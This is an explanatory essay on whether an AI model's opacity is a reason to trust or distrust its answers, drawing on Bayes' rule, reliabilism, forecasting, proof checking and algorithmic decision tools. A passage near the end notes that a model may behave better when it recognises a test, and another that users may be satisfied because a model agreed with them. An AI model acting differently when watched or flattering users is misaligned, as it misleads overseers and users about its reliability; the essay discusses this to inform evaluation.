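Written out in full, the argument that a model deserves authority because nobody understands it would go like this:

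1. Nobody can explain how the model reaches its answers.
2. If nobody can explain how a source reaches its answers, the source has knowledge beyond human reach.
3. People should accept the answers of a source with such knowledge without checking them.
4. Therefore, people should accept the model's answers without checking them.

Opacity alone is not a good reason to defer to a model. Hardly anyone says outright that it is, but talk of "chess from another dimension" encourages the idea. Saying that nobody understands these models is too strong, since researchers can follow the main steps behind some answers. Even if it were true, it would not follow that a model has knowledge beyond human reach. A language model with random weights is at least as hard to interpret as a trained one, and it produces gibberish. Superior knowledge would not make checking unnecessary either, since chess programs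 encode knowledge that no grandmaster has and still lose games to one another.

Someone might argue more modestly that opacity at least makes an answer more likely to be right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, can test this:

P(right | opaque) = P(opaque | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(opaque | right) × P(right) + P(opaque | wrong) × P(wrong)]

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a model names the right capital for 70% of countries. It carries out the same billions of multiplications whether it names the right city or the wrong one, so its answer is certain to be opaque in both cases. The formula then gives

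(1 × 0.7) ÷ (1 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3) = 0.7

which is the probability we started with. The same thing happens with any other starting figure, because evidence changes a probability only if it is more likely in one case than in the other.

Right answers may be easier or harder to explain than wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. If researchers could explain 30% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, an answer they could not explain would have a 67% chance of being right. If they could explain 20% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the chance would be 73%. Someone would have to check a real model's answers to find out which kind is easier to explain.

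### Aren't the best models the hardest to understand?

Opacity might be a sign of ability, since more capable models are often more opaque, partly because they have more weights. Suppose half of all models are good at some task, and that 80% of the good ones are opaque, compared with 40% of the others. Someone who learns only that a model is opaque should then raise the probability that it is good from 50% to 67%.

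A model's size is evidence of its ability in the way that a wine's price is evidence of its quality, and each matters much less once someone has tested the model or tasted the wine. Suppose two models have each answered 900 out of 1,000 similar questions correctly, and one is a short list of rules while the other has 100 billion weights. There is no reason to trust the larger one more on the next question of that kind, because any ability the extra weights provide has already affected its score. If the test had only five questions, the model's size might still be worth considering.

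It is also unclear how often opacity and accuracy go together. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) accept that deep networks tend to outperform systems that are easier to inspect. But in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

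The two views are compatible if they concern different kinds of data. Simple models often do well on tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of arrests. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation.

### Does opacity make an answer worthless?

The calculation with Bayes' rule also counts against people who dismiss everything an opaque model produces, because opacity neither raises nor lowers the 70%. If people were justified in believing only results whose every step they had followed, scientists would have to give up most of what they have learned from computers.

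*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) responds to this problem with a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a researcher is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The theory adapts an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next one will be good too.

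Durán and Formanek list several kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They suggest that their account could extend to other uses of computers, but some of the evidence is harder to get for a language model:

| Evidence | For a simulation of an epidemic | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program correctly solves the equations that scientists chose | Nobody chose equations for the learned weights to solve |
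| Validation | The results match recorded cases of the disease | The answers match known answers |
| Robustness | Different simulations give similar results | Different models give similar answers, but may share training data |
| History | The same techniques have worked before | Similar models have worked before, on some tasks |
| Expert knowledge | Experts chose the assumptions and can judge the results | Experts can judge many answers, but did not choose the assumptions |

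Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and the other simulated whole populations connected by travel. The two produced similar timing for the epidemic's peak, although the second had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. Because the simulations worked so differently, the similar results were good evidence about the timing.

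Agreement between language models may be weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. If they learned from the same web pages and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 80%.

One objection to reliabilism is that people need a way to know which processes are reliable. They could test a simulation with another method, but then they would need a reason to trust that method. Traditional reliabilists reply that a process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone knows it is. Durán and Formanek think scientists should be able to give reasons for trusting their methods, but admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. In practice it often ends with an observation, such as where a storm reached the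 coast.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that a network's past accuracy gives inductive support for its outputs, but that induction alone usually falls short of what scientific disciplines demand. Duede adds that, apart from past accuracy, nobody has established a reason to think a network is reliable that doesn't depend on understanding its logic. Induction does fall short in mathematics, where a million confirmed cases do not prove a theorem. In weather forecasting, though, past accuracy is a large part of what forecasters mean by a good method.

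Reliabilists also have to say which process they mean. A language model might be reliable at arithmetic, unreliable at legal citations and somewhere in between on questions in general, so whether to trust its next answer depends on how someone groups the questions.

### Ninety out of a hundred

Suppose someone checks 100 of a model's answers and finds that 90 are right. How likely is the next one to be right? If every level of accuracy from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the checks, Bayes' rule gives

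(90 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 0.89

The starting assumption has the same effect as adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which keeps the estimate from reaching 0% or 100%. With 9 right answers out of 10, the estimate is only 83%. Even after 100 checks, the model's true accuracy could easily be anywhere between 82% and 95%.

The calculation also assumes that the next question is like the previous ones. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions were easy, and the model correctly answered 79 of those and 11 of the 20 hard ones. Its overall score is 90%, but its estimated chance of answering another hard question correctly is 12 ÷ 22, or about 55%. People are especially likely to ask a model hard questions, because they can answer the easy ones themselves.

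*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) cites an example from the philosopher Leibniz. The Greeks, the Romans and every other people known to them had always seen day turn to night and night to day within 24 hours. Few rules could have had a longer or more consistent track record. But this one fails on Nova Zembla, an Arctic archipelago where the sun stays up for weeks in summer, and no number of observations from Athens would have revealed the exception.

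Google DeepMind's hurricane model has a track record that forecasters can use. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In the 2026 season up to 6 September, it predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength.

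A forecaster therefore has better reason to defer to the model about a storm's path than about its wind speed. Every storm also tests the model again within days. The model's record would be less helpful for a storm unlike any in the data, which is one reason to keep human forecasters involved.

For factual questions, it matters how often a model guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience, and published the figures below in October and November 2026. To show why they matter, the last column assumes that each model knows the answers to exactly half of the questions:

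| Model | How often it guessed when it could not answer correctly | Chance that an answer it gives is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% |

Out of 100 questions, GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would answer 50 correctly and about 30 incorrectly, and leave the rest unanswered. The last column is not a ranking, because the models differ in how much knowledge they contain and the firm did not test them all at the same effort setting. Nobody fully understands any of these models, yet an answer from one could deserve much more confidence than an answer from another.

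A user can't always tell from a model's phrasing whether an answer is a guess. Schliesser quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately". A mathematician who says "I think this works, but I'm not sure about the third step" tells a colleague which step to check.

### Checking one answer

A track record gives the odds for a whole class of questions, whereas a check can test the answer in front of you. Suppose a model writes a proof that has an even chance of being correct. A checker accepts 99% of correct proofs and 0.1% of incorrect ones, and it accepts this one. The probability that the proof is correct is now

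(0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.999

Even a proof that started with a 1 in 100 chance of being correct would have a 91% chance after the checker accepted it. The improvement depends mostly on how rarely the checker accepts bad proofs. If it accepted 30% of them, a proof that started with an even chance would rise only to 77%. The calculation does not depend on how the model came up with the proof.

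In October 2026 OpenAI provided a large test of this idea by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with code for Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own figure, which is 42% of the main results.

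A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two papers derived from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Three out of 722 is less than half a percent, but the model's error rate was still unknown because nobody had closely examined all the unchecked proofs. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

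If Lean has checked the proof in a manuscript, the reader hardly needs to trust the model. For an unchecked manuscript from the same release, the reader has to rely on the model's record or find an expert with time to read it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first.

The published papers are a poor guide to how the model would do on a new problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, which fell into 372 groups of related results. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would give mathematicians a better idea of how often it succeeds on different kinds of problem.

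Lean cannot check everything that matters. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that mathematicians must still assess a result's assumptions and significance. Someone must also check that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. If the code defines "prime number" incorrectly, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Schliesser expects skilled checkers to become more valuable as AI solves the easier problems, because answers to the remaining ones will be harder and more expensive to check.

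Some answers are easier to check. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the source of the "seed" numbers behind widely used US cryptography standards. The National Security Agency had supplied the numbers without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. People looking for the source had followed an agency employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase, but Claude worked out that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

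Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. Anyone with the procedure can run it and compare its output with the published seeds, and a wrong procedure would be extremely unlikely to produce the same long numbers. Claude's answer passed this test, which does not depend on the model, even though the model is opaque. The employee's story was wrong, although it was easy to understand and came from someone with inside knowledge.

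Duede distinguishes the context of discovery, where scientists look for promising ideas, from the context of justification, where they defend a finding. Duede argues that opacity causes trouble only when scientists treat a network's output as the finding itself. In one example, mathematicians trained a network to predict a knot's signature, which is an algebraic property, from its geometric properties. The network was right 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, which suggested that the properties were connected.

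The mathematicians then found that three of the geometric quantities accounted for most of the network's success. They guessed a formula, found knots for which it failed, and refined it into a theorem that they could prove without relying on the network.

In Duede's other example, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1, the network scored 0.85 and the best existing theory 0.583. Scientists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. They could then improve the theory and defend it on ordinary scientific grounds.

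This is a sensible way to use an opaque model when a proof or a better theory is available, but often neither is. A coastal town that has to decide tonight whether to evacuate needs the forecast itself. Duede gives protein structure prediction as a case where the output is the finding, and concludes that such findings need transparency to be justified. That seems too strict, because biologists can compare a sample of the predicted structures with measured ones without knowing how the network produced them.

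### Medicines and judges

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, they had evidence that the drug helped without a full explanation of how.

A good explanation can do harm if nobody has tested it. Surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy for decades because of a plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. About half of the drugs that reach the final phase of trials fail there, although researchers usually had some reason to expect them to work.

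These examples are good evidence against the rule that nobody should rely on something they can't explain, but they are weaker support for relying on a chatbot. A drug is a fixed substance, and regulators approve it for particular illnesses after trials on patients who have them. A language model will answer questions about almost anything, and its developer may replace it next month. To deserve the same kind of trust, it would need testing for each important use and again after each major change.

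Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's. But they worry that doctors will not be able to understand in any meaningful way how the AI reached its verdict. This matters to a patient choosing between surgery and drugs, who may want to know how much the verdict depended on living longer and how much on avoiding pain.

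People are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues point out that judges and loan officers can give reasons for their decisions but often don't know what caused them. A well-dressed applicant may get a loan because of the impression they made in the first few seconds of a meeting. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, even when they do their best to ignore it. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, though that view may rest on little more than an impression.

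Zerilli and colleagues conclude that it is usually unfair to demand an account of an algorithm's inner workings when nobody demands an account of how a judge's brain works. They think people still have a right to the kind of explanation they give each other, such as which factors counted most. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that fewer trips at night would have qualified her for the cheapest rate.

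Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs the double standard argument in two steps. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent. The second step does not follow if society should also demand more of human decision-makers. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends higher standards for algorithms in certain situations.

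Judges make somewhat different mistakes from one another, but if a thousand courts used the same model, an error in it could affect all of them in the same way. Zerilli and colleagues respond to a related worry by noting that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country. They argue that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. That is reasonable, but it implies that a widely used model should meet a very high standard.

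Researchers can also test a model more thoroughly than they can test a judge. They can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's name, whereas a judge would notice the repetition. For important decisions, Zerilli and colleagues recommend auditing how well the decision-maker performs, whether it is a person or a machine. The comparison with judges therefore supports deferring to a model only if the model performs well in the audit.

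### When a simpler model would do

Rudin thinks that, for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, it is usually better to avoid the problem by using a model that people can understand. Many US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, and its exact workings are a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS found a set of rules that performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person meets any one of these conditions:

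- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

A model with fewer inputs leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. Judges also need to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges must weigh it separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

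Rudin proposes that, for certain important decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would only require companies to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative. Either rule would make a seller show what advantage the black box offers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that black boxes would rarely be used for such decisions if the burden of proof were on whoever deploys the model.

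COMPAS is not a neural network, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. This makes it a better argument against secrecy than against deep learning. The harder cases are those where the opaque model is more accurate. If a network finds 95 of 100 cancers and a transparent model finds 90, choosing the transparent one would mean missing five more. Rudin hasn't yet come across an important decision that needed a complete black box, but says one could exist.

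### What a mechanism adds

Knowing how a model works is most useful when conditions change. The theory of a tilted, rotating Earth explains why day and night alternate in Athens, and it also predicts that they won't in an Arctic summer. Researchers who know that a small network adds numbers by the Pizza method, which represents them as points on a circle, can predict that its answers will be less certain when the two numbers it is adding are on opposite sides of the circle.

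Without such knowledge, a model can pass every test for the wrong reason. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which marks the type of X-ray machine. This may have helped because very sick patients are more likely to need a portable machine. The network could have scored well for years in hospitals that labelled their images this way, then failed in one that didn't. Pomerleau's steering network, which relied on roadside grass, had a similar weakness.

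A model can predict its data accurately and still be dangerous to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals usually send these patients straight to intensive care, which saves many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would deny asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk. A doctor who thought carefully about the hospital's records might have foreseen this without looking inside the network, but nobody could have seen it from a high accuracy score.

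In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that knowledge of a network's inner workings usually matters less than evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon it models. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need attention. But it is less reliable on darker skin because most of its training images showed white skin.

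Another, called Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 conditions. It does surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspect this is because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. The network may therefore be tracking doctors' decisions as well as disease. The last is Wang and Kosinski's network for guessing sexual orientation from photographs. It may respond to grooming and the conventions of dating profiles, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the biological theory the study was meant to support.

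The comparison makes a good case that opacity is not the main obstacle to learning from these networks. But Sullivan asks whether a model helps people understand something, not whether they should rely on its answers. Deep Patient's predictions of schizophrenia might be useful even if nobody learns anything about the illness from them.

Evidence about the link may also require looking inside the model. Sullivan recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, because they can reveal that a network is telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Rudin is more doubtful about these maps. In one example, a picture's map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its map for "flute".

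Another reason to examine a language model's internals is that it may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make its track record look better than its ordinary behaviour. If the model doesn't write that it suspects a test, studying its activations, for example with natural language autoencoders, may be the only way to detect the suspicion.

Methods for explaining a model can reveal a problem, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe. Rudin points out that an explanation that matches a model's behaviour 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the unusual cases may well be in that 10%. Understanding how a model works is also no substitute for a record of its accuracy, since even a device as easy to understand as a kitchen scale may be 50 grams out.

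### Questions without an answer key

The reasons to trust a hurricane forecast or a proof mostly don't apply to the personal questions people bring to chatbots. No program can check the answers, and later events don't show whether they were right. If someone leaves her partner and is happy, she still won't know how happy she would have been if she had stayed. Nobody can therefore calculate how often the model is right. A developer could count satisfied users instead, but people may be satisfied because the model agreed with them.

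Almost everyone agrees on the answers to some moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture a dog for fun. If a model answered 100 out of 100 such questions correctly, that would be some evidence that it had learned common moral opinion. It would not be evidence that the model can judge whether it is wrong to eat meat, and neither would more correct answers to easy questions. People disagree about eating meat, so a tester would have to decide which answer to mark as correct.

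A model can still be useful for such questions, because many of them have factual parts. Someone deciding whether to take a new job can use a model to find out how much notice her lease requires, then check the lease. She can also judge the model's arguments on their merits. If one argument is that the job means a two-hour commute, she can confirm that on a map, but the model has no track record on whether the job is worth it.
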